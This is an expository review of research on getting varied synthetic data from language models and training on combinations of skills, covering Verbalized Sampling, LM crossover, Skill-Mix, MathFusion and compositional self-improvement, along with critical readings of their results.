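Asking a model five times for a joke about coffee may get the same joke five times. Asking once for five jokes gives more variety, because each joke then depends on the ones before it. A Verbalized Sampling prompt also asks for a probability with each answer, and can limit the answers to those with a probability below, say, 10%. Zhang, Yu and colleagues argue that the most typical reply to such a prompt is a distribution of answers close to the distribution the model learned before post-training. When they asked Claude 4 Sonnet for US states this way, the probabilities it gave, averaged over ten trials, closely matched how often the states appeared in a large body of training text.

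In creative writing, the method produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much variety as asking for one answer at a time, by the similarity measure. It kept variety at around 30% on the 70-billion-parameter model whose poems had fallen to 10.8% variety. The simplest version lowered quality somewhat, as graded by another model, but larger models lost less quality and gained more variety.

Human raters found a smaller advantage over an ordinary list. On a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), pairs of jokes scored 1.83 when requested singly, 2.93 when requested as a list, and 3.01 when requested with probabilities. Nearly all the improvement for jokes came from asking for several at once. The probabilities mattered more for poems, which scored 1.90, 2.07 and 2.39.

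An independent check found no clear benefit from the probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) asked models for up to 100 valid answers to simple questions. With GPT-4o, a plain request for all the answers reached 92.8% coverage, while the version with probabilities reached 87.2%. With Llama 8B, the figures were 92.4% and 93.8%. The original Verbalized Sampling prompt did worse with both models, reaching 77.6% with GPT-4o and 89.3% with Llama 8B. These questions had short answers that are easy to list, so the result may not apply to poems. Still, it makes a plain request for a list the natural baseline for more elaborate prompts.

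### Placing parent outputs in the prompt

A prompt can also contain earlier outputs for the model to combine. *Language Model Crossover* (Meyerson, Nelson and colleagues, 2023) borrows this idea from evolutionary algorithms, which improve a population of candidate solutions by mixing and altering the better ones. A program lists a few "parents" in the prompt, and the model continues the list with another item of the same kind. The program then checks whether this "offspring" is valid and, if so, can use it as a parent later.

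The first experiment used strings of six 0s and 1s and a model with 800 million parameters. With more parent strings in the prompt, the share of valid offspring approached 100%. The number of new strings peaked at four parents, because with five the model more often copied one of them. Offspring resembled their parents, which is necessary for the process to build on earlier successes.

A harder test used Python programs that construct simulated walking robots. With a 6-billion-parameter model, about 30% of the outputs were valid. Prompts with two or three parents generally led to a wider range of robots than prompts with one. Recombination may explain this, but extra parents also show the model more clearly what a valid program looks like. Consistent with the second explanation, a single parent produced no valid offspring when the prompt did not end with the opening line of a new program.

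Two other experiments separate the possible causes better. In one, the model rewrote gloomy quotations to sound positive, and a separate program scored the results. Using selected outputs as parents for new ones gave better results than drawing the same number of sentences from the original quotations alone, so building on earlier outputs helped. In the other, the model combined prompts for an image generator to make the pictures redder, greener or bluer. It clearly outperformed a program that cut prompts apart and spliced them at random. That advantage disappeared when Meyerson and colleagues removed the line describing the task, so the gain in this experiment depended on telling the model what to aim for.

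All of these experiments left the weights fixed. Some later evolutionary systems also retrain the model on what the search finds.

### Repeated changes without selection

When a system both generates and selects programs, it is hard to tell which step narrows the results. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) removed selection. They gave a model a short program for steering an agent around a grid, asked for a changed version, and repeated this 300 times, accepting every valid change. They then counted the distinct programs and the distinct "skeletons", which keep a program's structure but ignore details such as whether the agent turns left or right.

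With Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, trying 50 wordings of the request on three starting programs produced 150 chains. Of these, 87% visited fewer than 20 skeletons, and the median was about 10. A conventional method, which replaces a random part of the program with randomly generated code, visited about 143. Many chains ended up alternating between a few programs.

The wording made an enormous difference. These are averages over 30 repeats from one starting program:

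| Instruction | Distinct programs | Distinct skeletons |
|---|---|---|
| "Generate a program that includes exploratory modifications." | 269 | 140 |
| "Create a program with minor but meaningful modifications." | 52 | 6 |
| "Produce a program that has been slightly restructured." | 44 | 16 |
| "Generate a program with a small mutation applied." | 52 | 1.7 |

The first instruction roughly matched the conventional method. The last asks for a small change, so a model that keeps the structure is arguably following it. But Gurkan and colleagues also found that wordings with similar meanings could produce very different results, and only a few of the 50 sustained much exploration.

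Variety also depended on the model. Claude Sonnet 4 produced as few as six programs with a single skeleton, while GPT-5 Mini with reasoning on produced up to 301 programs and 225 skeletons. The researchers ran each combination of model and prompt only once, so the ranking is tentative.

The result suggests that a recombination loop might repeat itself, but it does not test one directly. Each request showed the model only the current program, so the model had no record of what it had already tried and no second parent to draw on. The measure also did not account for what the programs did. Random code can take many forms without being useful, and programs with the same structure can behave differently.

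### Whether more variety trains a better model

Variety could matter for training because similar examples teach a model much the same thing. *PRISM* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning stalls when all of a model's attempts follow the same approach, because the rewards then only compare versions of one solution. The paper trains models to give different valid answers on demand, and reports that this preserves variety during later training on mathematics and code. Training can then reward a wider range of approaches, but preserving variety does not in itself make the model more capable.

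Zhang, Yu and colleagues also compared the prompting methods by training models on the data they produced. They had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each write 1,000 competition-style mathematics questions with each method. Qwen3-32B wrote the solutions, and the researchers fine-tuned three smaller Qwen models on the questions and solutions. Average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks was 32.8% before training. It fell to 30.6% after training on questions requested one at a time, but rose to 34.3% with questions requested in lists and 36.1% with Verbalized Sampling. A version of Verbalized Sampling in which they requested further batches in the same conversation reached 37.5%.

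Changing only the prompt made a difference of 6.9 points, enough to turn a loss into a gain. An ordinary list accounted for more than half of that difference. Zhang, Yu and colleagues credit the variety of the questions, but the prompts may also have changed how hard or how well posed the questions were, and average accuracy can't show whether they did.

Larger models wrote both the questions and the solutions used to train the three models, so the gain came from stronger teachers rather than from the models' own outputs. The varied questions may have helped by eliciting solutions from Qwen3-32B that the students could learn more from. That would fit the result from Nakamura and colleagues, whose models trained on their own unprompted text and whose scores did not track the variety of that text. A wider range of questions helps more when the answers contain something the student hasn't learned.

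## Training on combinations of skills and concepts

A more direct way to use recombination is to prompt a model to combine specific skills or concepts, then train a model on the output. For instance, the prompt might ask for a sentence about gardening that contains both a metaphor and a logical fallacy, or for an exercise that needs two mathematical concepts. No rule determines how the model combines them, so the answer may be wrong or may not include both.

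### The counting argument

The usual reason to expect training on combinations of skills to help is that combinations vastly outnumber examples. Gwern's count of 499,500 pairs among 1,000 items also applies to 1,000 skills, which form about 166 million triples and about 8 trillion sets of five. Meta trained LLaMA-2 on 2 trillion tokens, or about one token for every four sets of five. A long passage can show many skills at once, so the number of tokens doesn't strictly limit how many combinations appear. But common skills often appear together, and most of the larger combinations probably never appear.

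A fine-tuning set covers far fewer triples. If 10,000 texts each showed a different triple, they would cover 0.006% of the total. A model that can handle most triples must therefore have learned something general about combining skills. We can't tell from this count whether a few thousand examples are enough to teach this.

### From pairs and triples to larger combinations

Zhao, Kaur and colleagues (2024), in *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?*, tested whether training on examples that combine a few skills teaches a model to combine more. They used Skill-Mix, a test that gives a model a topic and k language skills and asks for a text of at most k − 1 sentences (one sentence when k is 1) that shows all the skills without naming them. A grader model gives one point for each skill shown and one each for staying on topic, keeping to the sentence limit and making sense. The scores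 below count a text as a success only if it gets full marks.

The test covers 101 skills, each with its own Wikipedia entry. The researchers built the training combinations from 53 literary and rhetorical skills. They held out the other 48, which come from areas such as logic, common sense and reasoning about other people's beliefs. They also held out half of the 100 topics.

GPT-4 both wrote and graded the training texts. It made about 5,000 attempts at single skills, 10,000 at pairs and 10,000 at triples, and the researchers kept the 4,077, 6,277 and 3,603 texts that earned full marks. They then fine-tuned two smaller models, LLaMA-2-13B-Chat and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2. These are the success rates on held-out skills and topics, counting the best of three attempts at each combination:

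| Model and training texts | 2 skills | 3 skills | 4 skills | 5 skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2, before training | 28% | 4% | 1% | 0% |
| LLaMA-2, single skills | 43% | 5% | 1% | 0% |
| LLaMA-2, singles and pairs | 75% | 25% | 5% | 2% |
| LLaMA-2, singles, pairs and triples | 78% | 37% | 9% | 2% |
| Mistral, before training | 48% | 8% | 1% | 1% |
| Mistral, single skills | 64% | 20% | 5% | 4% |
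| Mistral, singles and pairs | 85% | 37% | 17% | 10% |
| Mistral, singles, pairs and triples | 86% | 49% | 26% | 13% |

Both models became better at combining four skills, although no training text was required to combine more than three. They also improved at combining skills they had never practised together. The single-skill training texts covered all 101 skills, including the held-out ones, so the experiment tests whether a model can combine skills it has practised separately. This is narrower than the abstract's phrase "previously unseen skills" suggests.

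Training LLaMA-2 on texts that each showed a single skill raised its success with one held-out skill from 46% to 87% but barely changed its success with three. Mistral gained more from the single-skill texts, so some of its improvement probably came from clearer examples of each skill.

The single-skill set was less than a third the size of the full set, so the amount of data might explain part of the difference, but a second comparison makes this less likely. On combinations drawn from all 101 skills, LLaMA-2 trained on 8,000 texts that included triples succeeded with three skills 30% of the time and with four skills 11% of the time. After training on about 10,000 texts that used only one or two skills, the rates were 17% and 1%.

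GPT-4 might also have favoured texts that resembled its own. When Claude 3 Opus regraded LLaMA-2's three-skill texts, the success rate rose from 7% before training to 57% after, compared with a rise from 2% to 33% when GPT-4 graded them. The two graders agreed on full marks in 29% of cases after training, so a preference for GPT-4's style can't explain most of the gain. Zhao and colleagues didn't repeat the experiment with different random seeds because of its cost.

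### What the students owed to GPT-4

GPT-4 could already combine five or six skills reasonably well, so both student models learned from a stronger teacher, which also selected the training texts. The experiment supports one step of the loop, that training on small combinations can improve performance on larger ones, but it does not show that a model could have written and selected those texts for itself.

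The missing experiment, training LLaMA-2 on the best of its own outputs, looks feasible. On the training skills, the original LLaMA-2 succeeded at least once in three attempts for 17% of pairs and 2% of triples. Its success rate per attempt must therefore lie between about 6% and 17% for pairs, and between 0.7% and 2% for triples. In 10,000 attempts at each, it would have produced roughly 600 to 1,700 good pairs and 70 to 200 good triples. GPT-4 produced far more, but more sampling could make up the difference. Selecting the good outputs would be harder, because using GPT-4 as the grader would mean relying on a stronger model again.

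The scores also don't separate sharpening from extension, because the original models had only three attempts at each combination.

Zhao and colleagues considered whether the students' combinations were new. Yu and colleagues, who created Skill-Mix, had estimated that a corpus of 2 trillion tokens would contain about 11% of the possible combinations of five uncommon skills and a topic. A model that succeeds more often than this must be producing some combinations that were not in its training data. After Zhao and colleagues added about 1,000 four-skill texts to the training set, both students succeeded 6% of the time across all the uncommon skills, which is below that threshold. On the skills used in the training combinations, LLaMA-2 reached 16% and Mistral 23%. The evidence that the students could produce new combinations is therefore limited to the kinds of skill they were trained to combine.

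### Combined against uncombined examples

Skill-Mix rewards what its training texts demonstrate. To learn whether combined examples also improve more general abilities, researchers need to compare training on them with training on the same amount of uncombined material from the same writer. Two studies come close to making this comparison.

In *Instruct-SkillMix* (Kaur, Park and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4-Turbo listed skills that are useful for answering requests, then wrote a question and an answer for each random pair of skills. When it combined critical thinking and communication with literature and language skills, it wrote a teacher's request for help planning a course on American literature. Such requests have no answer key to check replies against. The questions and answers were used to train small models that had not yet been trained as assistants.

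After training on 4,000 examples, LLaMA-3-8B reached a 42.76% win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 22.90% for Meta's own assistant version of the model. AlpacaEval 2.0 measures how often an AI judge prefers a model's answers to those of a reference model, with a correction for answer length.

But the second skill contributed little of this. Kaur and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on examples that GPT-4-Turbo wrote for either one skill or a pair. When the skills came from an existing dataset, using pairs instead of single skills changed the win rate by +0.4, −0.1 and +0.9 percentage points at 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 examples. Pairs scored 3.5 to 5.4 points higher on WildBench, a set of harder requests from real users, but slightly lower on MT-Bench at the two smaller sizes. When GPT-4-Turbo supplied its own list of skills, the win rates after 1,000 examples were identical and the WildBench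 scores differed by 0.3.

The choice of the model that wrote the examples made a much larger difference. With 1,000 examples, replacing an older GPT-4 with GPT-4-Turbo raised the win rate from 15.01% to 27.48%. The skill list also helped, since training on GPT-4-Turbo's answers to questions from the existing dataset produced a win rate of only 19.62%.

Pairing had a small effect, possibly because a realistic request needs many skills even if the prompt names only one. A teacher's question about a literature course, for example, would probably involve communication anyway. The comparison therefore measures the value of naming a second skill, and can't show how well a student would do on examples that needed only one.

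The other study, *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data for Language Models* (Qin, Dong and colleagues, 2025), is about mathematics. It introduces SynthLLM, a system that starts from about 520,000 mathematics documents from the web. Mistral-Large wrote the questions and Qwen2.5-Math-72B answered them, but nobody checked the answers. The models trained on this data were Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, much smaller than the two models that wrote it.

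SynthLLM generates questions at three levels. At Level 1, it copies questions from a document and writes others inspired by the document. At Level 2, it lists the document's topics and concepts and generates a question that combines a random selection of them.

Level 3 combines concepts from different documents, using a graph of about 32,000 topics and 200,000 concepts. A link joins two items that appear in the same document. A program picks a topic, takes one or two steps to related topics, moves to a concept and takes three or four more steps from there. The chance of following a link is almost exactly proportional to how often the two items appear together, so the walk tends to stay among related ideas but still reaches combinations that no single document contains. The program then finds the two documents that best match the chosen concepts, and Mistral-Large writes a question from the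 concepts and documents.

The 3-billion-parameter student averaged 37.8% on six mathematics benchmarks after training on 2.3 million Level 1 examples, 39.6% with 2.6 million Level 2 examples, and 40.3% with 2.6 million Level 3 examples. The 1-billion-parameter student averaged 22.2%, 21.0% and 23.4% on the same three levels. Combining concepts across documents (Level 3) therefore raised the larger student's score by 2.5 points over Level 1 and the smaller student's by 1.2. Combining them within a document (Level 2) helped only the larger student.

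Even these gains may be partly due to longer answers. The median Level 3 answer was about 50% longer than the median Level 1 answer. Since there were also more Level 3 examples, the Level 3 students probably trained on around 70% more answer text. A comparison with equal numbers of tokens would be fairer.

Combination had a clearer advantage when documents were scarce. Qin and colleagues used each of several methods to produce up to 300,000 questions from 2,000 documents, then trained the 8-billion-parameter model on them. Rewording existing questions or rewriting them for different personas soon stopped improving the model, while both kinds of combination continued to improve it. But the combination methods could draw on the full documents, whereas the other two methods started from about 6,500 extracted questions. The extra material could account for some of the advantage.

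Qin and colleagues also measured how the benefit grows with the amount of data. They fitted the error rate L on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, to

L(D) = B / (D_l + D^β) + E,

where D is the number of synthetic tokens, D_l represents what the model had already learned, β controls how quickly the error falls, B sets the scale, and E is the error that no amount of this data would remove. The curve fitted well up to 4.5 billion tokens, where the 8-billion-parameter model reached 71.3% accuracy. The widely quoted finding that improvement levels off near 300 billion tokens is a projection to 67 times that amount. The fit also pools all three levels, so it can't show whether combined data keeps its advantage as the amount grows.

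### Choosing which skills to combine

Random pairing produces some combinations that make little sense and others so familiar that a model learns little from them. Wei, Du and colleagues (2026) looked for combinations between these extremes in *Towards Compositional Generalization of LLMs via Skill Taxonomy Guided Data Synthesis*. Their system, STEPS, labels existing instructions with the skills they require and links skills that occur together, giving more weight to more common links. It then repeatedly merges groups of skills until they form a tree, with closely related skills on neighbouring branches.

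STEPS scores each candidate skill by how much new structure it would add to the skills already chosen. The score is

gain = −Σ [g(α) / vol(G)] · log[vol(α) / vol(α⁻)].

Here α is a group in the tree and α⁻ is the larger group containing it. The volume vol(α) is the total weight of the links attached to skills in the group, g(α) is the weight of the links leading out of the group, and vol(G) is the volume of the whole graph. The sum runs up the tree from the candidate skill and stops just before the first group that also contains the skills already chosen.

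Suppose the whole graph has a volume of 1,000. Geometry has a volume of 10 and belongs to a mathematics group with a volume of 100, of which 40 leads out of the group. If algebra, in the same group, is already chosen, adding geometry gains 10/1,000 × log₂(100/10), or about 0.03. If the only skill chosen so far is poetry, which joins mathematics only at the top of the tree, the sum also includes 40/1,000 × log₂(1,000/100), which raises the gain to about 0.17, five times as large.

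Always taking the largest gain would favour distant skills that may not fit together, so STEPS searches nearby branches first and gradually widens its range. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, training on unrestricted combinations lowered the WildBench score from 34.2 to 29.3, while training on the restricted ones raised it to 36.3. For creative prompting, this suggests that the most distant combinations can make worse training data than moderately distant ones.

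A model such as GPT-4.1 wrote the combined examples, using an existing example of each skill as a guide. Wei and colleagues constrained the format of its output but describe no check on whether the answers were right. One of their showcase examples asks for a vault compartment whose three dimensions add up to 24 and multiply to 160, and the answer contains a program that would stop with an error every time. The program rounds the dimensions to 8, 14.63 and 1.37, which multiply to 160.34, and then rejects any product more than 0.01 away from 160.

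Wei and colleagues compared 4,000 of their examples with 4,000 from Instruct-SkillMix, which pairs skills at random. These are the WildBench scores of students that were already assistants:

| Student | Before training | Random pairs | STEPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 45.4 | 39.6 | 45.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 34.2 | 30.8 | 36.3 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 28.6 | 10.3 | 29.0 |

STEPS beat random pairing in all three cases, but mostly because random pairing made the assistant models worse. STEPS improved on the original assistant models by only 0.3, 2.1 and 0.4 points, even with help from a stronger teacher. Models without assistant training gained far more from both datasets.

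The advantage over random pairing is also hard to trust until someone explains a large discrepancy in the reported results. Wei and colleagues report that Llama-3-8B, without prior assistant training, reached a win rate of only 0.47% on AlpacaEval 2.0 after training on Instruct-SkillMix. Kaur and colleagues had reported 42.76% for the same kind of student and the same number of examples. Something about the training or the test must have differed greatly.

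In Wei and colleagues' experiment, training on 4,000 single-skill instructions gave a WildBench score of −22.75, and adding 500 examples with two skills each raised it to 23.91. The gain may not be due only to combining skills. Wei and colleagues don't say who wrote the single-skill instructions, and if these came from the existing collection, the 500 added examples were also the student's first from a much stronger writer. That would explain why the gain was so much larger than the one found by Kaur and colleagues, who used the same writer for both kinds of example.

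### Fusing two problems into one

A prompt can also supply two complete problems and ask for one new problem. In *MathFusion*, Pei, Wu and colleagues (2025) matched each problem in two standard mathematics collections with the most similar other problem, then had GPT-4o-mini fuse each pair in three ways. One pair consists of a problem about a boat that makes four trips a day for two days, carrying 12 people each time, and a problem about a school outing with four buses.

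Sequential fusion uses the answer to the first problem in the second. The boat carries 96 people, so the new problem puts 96 people on the first bus, and the solver must find the total on all four buses. Conditional fusion keeps both problems intact and combines them in a question about which form of transport carries more people. Parallel fusion changes the details and joins the problems more loosely. In the paper's example, the new question is how many people the boat and buses carry over two days, but it is unclear whether the buses run on both days.

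GPT-4o-mini also wrote the solutions, and Pei and colleagues acknowledge that errors and ambiguities in the problems and solutions are hard to detect. They trained three student models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on the 15,000 original problems plus 45,000 fused ones. Average accuracy on six benchmarks was about 18 percentage points higher than after training on the originals alone. For Llama3-8B, it rose from 22.2% to 39.0%.

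Combining may not explain all of the gain, because the fused set was also four times as large and most of its solutions came from GPT-4o-mini. Pei and colleagues found that a mathematical model could predict the new solutions much more easily than the original ones, and they suggest this may make the new solutions easier to learn from. Some of the gain may therefore have come from the way GPT-4o-mini writes out its solutions.

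The differences were much smaller when the datasets were the same size. With 60,000 examples from DART-Math, which mainly adds more solutions to existing difficult problems, the three student models averaged 47.4%, 32.9% and 37.6%. With the same number from MathFusion, they averaged 47.5%, 36.1% and 39.0%. MathFusion led by 0.1 to 3.2 points, but a different group had built DART-Math, so the datasets also differed in their solutions and in the model that wrote them.

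Sequential and parallel fusion worked better than conditional fusion. When Llama3-8B was trained on the original problems plus 15,000 fused ones, it averaged 35.6% with sequential fusion, 35.3% with parallel fusion and 31.3% with conditional fusion. GPT-4o-mini wrote all three sets, so this is better evidence that how problems are combined matters. Pei and colleagues suggest that conditional fusion teaches less because the student model can solve the two problems separately and then compare the answers.

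*LM-mixup* (2025) uses a more general prompt to merge two examples of the same kind of task, and asks for subtle links and non-obvious insights. Instruction evolution, the method behind WizardMath, usually changes one problem at a time, for instance by making it harder. Mistral-7B averaged 33.1% after training on 418,000 WizardMath examples, compared with 36.1% after training on 60,000 MathFusion examples. This suggests that fusion may use data more efficiently, but here too the pipelines differed in other ways.

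A better test of fusion would have GPT-4o-mini write 45,000 new problems, each based on a single original, and solve them in the same style. Training the same students on these would show how much of the 18 points came from fusion. To test self-improvement, the student itself would have to write both sets.

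## Building harder examples from parts the model can already solve

MathFusion relied on GPT-4o-mini to solve its fused problems. Answers can also come from a composition rule, which combines the answers to a problem's parts into an answer to the whole. With such a rule, a model that can solve only the parts can produce training examples for the whole problem without a stronger teacher.

*Compositional Self-Improvement* (Shin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared this method with plain self-training on the same problems. The comparison is unusually clean, but it covers a narrow kind of recombination. People decided how to split each problem and how to join the answers, so the model could not combine things in unexpected ways.

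### Splitting, answering and joining

Each round starts with problems harder than those the model has practised and a plan for splitting each one. The current model answers the parts, using its earlier answers where a later part depends on them. A rule combines these answers into a label, the answer the model will learn to give for the whole problem. An optional filter discards suspect labels without consulting the correct answers. The model then trains on the remaining examples, which show the whole problem but not the split. It also practises some easier problems so that it doesn't forget how to solve them. The next round repeats this with the updated model and harder problems. In the plain version, the model answers each whole problem directly and trains on that answer.

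For addition, the rule cuts long numbers into blocks, adds each pair of blocks and writes the sums side by side. From 11 + 22 = 33 and 33 + 44 = 77, it gets 1133 + 2244 = 3377, which is correct. From 11 + 22 = 33 and 60 + 45 = 105, it gets 1160 + 2245 = 33105, but the correct answer is 3405. The model added both blocks correctly, but the rule can't carry the 1 in 105 into the block on the left. A filter can catch this error by rejecting any problem where the sum of a block other than the leftmost has more digits than the block.

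A rule is valid for a problem if correct answers to the parts always produce the correct answer to the whole. If f\*(x) is the correct answer to problem x, the parts are x₁ to x_m, and A is the rule, this means

A(f\*(x₁), …, f\*(x_m)) = f\*(x).

The addition rule is valid only when no carry crosses a block boundary.

### When joined answers make better labels

Let ε be the share of training examples in which the model gets at least one part wrong, and let ξ be the share on which the rule would fail even if every part were right. Every wrong label has at least one of these causes, so the share of wrong labels, ρ, is at most ε + ξ. Joined labels are therefore more accurate than direct answers whenever

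ε + ξ < ρ_direct,

where ρ_direct is the share of the same problems that the model gets wrong when it answers them whole. The labels don't have to be perfect. They only have to be wrong less often than the model's direct answers, which may be nearly always wrong on hard problems. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, because a wrong part doesn't always spoil the final answer.

Better labels don't guarantee a better model, so Shin and colleagues also bound the error of the model after training. With probability at least 1 − δ,

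new error ≤ 2ρ + 2√(log(2|H|/δ) / 2n) + τ.

Here n is the number of training examples, |H| is the number of functions the model could learn, and τ measures how far training falls short of the best possible fit to the labels. The proof assumes that one of those functions is correct. The factor of 2 in front of ρ arises because a model can disagree with the labels as often as the correct function does, but on different problems. If 2% of labels are wrong, the model could copy all of those errors and also answer another 2% of problems incorrectly, for a total error of 4%.

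The bound shows which quantities matter, but it is far too loose to predict the results. The small networks in these experiments have 14.2 million weights. Even at 16 bits per weight, the middle term is about 44 for the 160,000 new examples in the last addition round, but an error rate can't exceed 1. The bound also covers only the kinds of problem that pass the filter.

### Joined labels against direct ones

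The researchers used three small tasks so they could control each source of error. The tasks were addition, finding a route through a grid of connected rooms, and finding the longest run of a repeated symbol in a string. A program joined routes by inserting the moves through the corridors between rooms, and joined runs by keeping the longer of the two. For each task, the researchers trained a separate Transformer (the kind of network behind most language models) on correct answers to the easiest problems before the loop began.

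For each task, both methods started from the same model and used the same harder problems on the same schedule. After the last round, plain self-training solved no grid with more than one room and no sum longer than seven digits. With joined labels, average accuracy reached 80.9% on grids of 2 to 13 rooms and 93.7% on sums of 8 to 23 digits. On strings of 11 to 83 symbols, the original model already averaged 59.8%. Plain self-training raised this to 75.9% and joined labels to 97.6%.

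The advantage also appeared in two more realistic tasks. In one, Qwen3.5-2B, a 2-billion-parameter language model, wrote Bash pipelines, chains of text-processing commands in which each command passes its output to the next. For "output the first 5 lines" and "sort in descending order", the rule joins the model's two commands into `head -5 | sort -r`. In the first round, about 91% of joined labels were correct, compared with 8% of direct answers. After three rounds on pipelines of two, three and four commands, the model was 83% to 94% accurate at every length from two to six. With plain self-training, its accuracy never exceeded 11%.

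Part of this gain came from the model learning to answer in the right form. The original model replied to about 70% of multi-step instructions with a single command, and one round of training largely corrected this. Later rounds did more than fix the format, because accuracy kept rising even on longer pipelines whose commands the model could all write individually. However, between 83% and 99% of the test pipelines with three to six commands contained a two-command sequence from training, so the tests were less novel than they might seem from their length.

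The other task used MuSiQue, a collection of questions that take several steps, or hops, to answer from the passages supplied with them. To answer "What year did the person who issued the Royal Proclamation of 1763 die?", the model has to identify King George III and then find the year he died, 1820. Shin and colleagues tested Qwen3.5 models with 2, 4 and 9 billion parameters. After three rounds, joined labels gave an average accuracy 15.5, 11.3 and 17.1 percentage points higher, respectively, than plain self-training.

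These gains came even though many labels were wrong. In the first round, only 45% of the joined labels were correct for the smallest model, and 65% for the largest. The direct answers were worse, at 29% and 53%. Accuracy on four-hop questions also rose during the first two rounds, when the models trained only on questions with two or three hops.

### How far plain self-training can go

The failure of plain self-training on addition seems to conflict with earlier work. In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025) trained a network of about the same size on sums of up to 16 digits, written with the last digit first. In each round, the network answered 50,000 problems one digit longer than before and trained on its own unfiltered answers. It eventually added 100-digit numbers almost perfectly. Guessing can't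 explain success on sums that long, so this is persuasive evidence that plain self-training can extend what a model can do.

The method works when a model that has learned to solve n-digit problems can already solve many with n + 1 digits. Writing the last digit first helps, because each digit of the answer then depends on only a small part of the input. When numbers were written in the usual order, training without a filter broke down after a few rounds. The wrong answers were often too short, so Lee and colleagues discarded answers noticeably shorter than the longest ones in the batch. With this filter, a model that started with 10 digits was still more than 98% accurate at 70 digits after 60 rounds.

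Harder tasks needed a vote between separately trained models. For multiplication, the researchers kept an answer only if at least four of five models agreed on it. When multiplying a five-digit number by a six-digit number, the models averaged 31% accuracy, but 93.3% of the answers that passed the vote were correct. With both voting and the length filter, the models progressed from five-digit to nine-digit multiplication in 31 rounds. Without any filter, accuracy on six-digit problems was 13.7% after seven rounds. In mazes, voting among three models increased the length of paths they could solve from 9 steps to 30.

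To test whether this recipe could match joined labels, Shin and colleagues gave plain self-training the same length filter and one-digit steps. They also retrained their starting models to add eight-digit numbers. Plain self-training reached nine digits in the first round, then made no progress in the next 15. From ten digits onwards, most of its labels were wrong but had the right length, so they passed the filter. With joined labels, the models reached at least 97% accuracy at every length up to 23 digits in eight rounds, using about half the computing time.

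The starting data may explain why Lee and colleagues got much further. Their model for ordinary addition began with 2 million correct examples of 1 to 10 digits, whereas Shin and colleagues used 250,000 examples of 3 to 7 digits. With a better start, plain self-training might have kept pace. Still, the comparison shows that a valid rule helps, because joined labels only require the model to solve parts it has already learned, while plain self-training stalls if the model can't generalise to the next step.

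### Weak parts, invalid rules and missing coverage

Errors in the parts limited progress most clearly in the grid task. Shin and colleagues stopped the initial training at different points, then ran the same 12 rounds from each starting model. A model that solved 99.4% of single rooms finished with 80.9% accuracy on larger grids, while one that solved 79.9% of single rooms finished with 19.4%. A joined route fails if the route through any room fails, so the weaker model produced wrong labels for 38.1% of two-room grids in the first round, compared with 1.2% for the stronger one.

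The damage depends on whether the errors fall on the same problems. Suppose each problem has ten parts and the model answers each part correctly 90% of the time. If all the errors fall on the same problems, 90% of the joined labels are correct. About 35% are correct if the errors are independent, and none are correct if no two errors fall on the same problem.

If the rule for combining parts is invalid, making the parts more accurate won't fix it. Average accuracy on sums of 8 to 23 digits was 33.5% without the filter for carries and 93.7% with it. Random digits produce a carry across a given boundary about half the time, so without the filter, an answer joined from six blocks is right only about 3% of the time. The combining rule caused nearly all the wrong labels in the unfiltered runs.

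The filter removed every example with a carry across a block boundary, yet the model trained on the remaining examples could still solve test sums that the filter would have removed. Its training data contained carries inside blocks, and it may have learned to apply the same operation at other positions.

This did not happen in the longest-run task. Suppose a program joins 01111 to 11200. The correct answer is a run of six 1s, but the rule compares the two parts separately and gives a run of four. Filtering out such cases leaves only correct labels, but none of the remaining examples has a run longer than those in the original training set. With or without the filter, the model's accuracy approached zero when a run crossing the boundary was three symbols longer than any run in either part. Long runs are rare in random strings, so the model still scored 97.6% overall.

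The parts and the rule for combining them limit which answers the training examples can cover. If combining parts from a set only ever gives answers in that set, more rounds can't add anything outside it. That requires a different rule or new parts. Training may not penalise the gap much. If 0.1% of the training examples need a certain kind of answer, a model that never gives it loses only 0.1 percentage points of average accuracy.

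The Bash experiment tested a milder gap, in which the model practised 119 commands individually but only 89 of them appeared in the training pipelines. Average accuracy on pipelines of two to six commands was 88% when every command had appeared in a training pipeline, 73% when one had not, and 46% when none had. So the model had learned something general about joining commands, but it did much better with commands it had already seen in pipelines. A recombination loop that keeps using the same few skills could leave a similar gap.

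### What the model gained and what people supplied

A model that can solve the parts might not need retraining at all. Someone could split each test problem, have the original model answer the parts, and apply the rule. Shin and colleagues tried this too. These are the accuracies, with the final column for the model trained on joined labels:

| Test problems | Original model, whole problem | Original model, problem split for it | Retrained model, whole problem |
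|---|---|---|---|
| Grids of 2–13 rooms | 0.0% | 88.6% | 80.9% |
| Sums of 8–23 digits | 0.0% | 23.2% | 93.7% |
| Strings of 11–83 symbols | 59.8% | 87.9% | 97.6% |
| Bash, 2–6 commands | 5.2% | 94.9% | 88.1% |
| MuSiQue, 2 hops (9B model) | 43.1% | 63.4% | 59.2% |
| MuSiQue, 4 hops (9B model) | 38.3% | 43.9% | 51.5% |

On grids and Bash pipelines, splitting the problem worked better than retraining. The original model could already solve these problems when the rule split them, and training taught it to solve most of them without the split. That ability is now in the weights, which is useful if future problems won't be split for the model, but training didn't raise accuracy beyond what the original model could reach with the rule.

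Addition gives stronger evidence that training taught the model more than the splitting rule. Splitting solved 23.2% of the test sums, almost exactly those without a carry from one part to the next. The retrained model solved 93.7%, so it had learned to handle sums where splitting fails. The largest MuSiQue model also did better on four-hop questions after training than it did when the questions were split for it, perhaps because splitting requires every sub-answer to be right.

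The loop needed considerable outside help. People or programs written by people chose how to split each problem, how to join the answers, which labels to reject and when to move on to harder problems. MuSiQue's questions came already broken into sub-questions. The models also started with correct answers for parts such as 200,000 single-room grids, 119 Bash commands and 1,024 single-hop questions. In the task that ran longest, the model kept practising short strings with correct answers in every round.

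Plain self-training had the same starting answers and schedule, so the difference between the two methods comes from the splits and the rules, which people supplied. Shin and colleagues leave open how a model might discover such splits and rules itself. The experiment therefore shows only that a model can learn a known way of combining answers. This is closer to iterated amplification than to Gwern's daydreaming, which pairs ideas at random without a given rule for turning two facts into a third.

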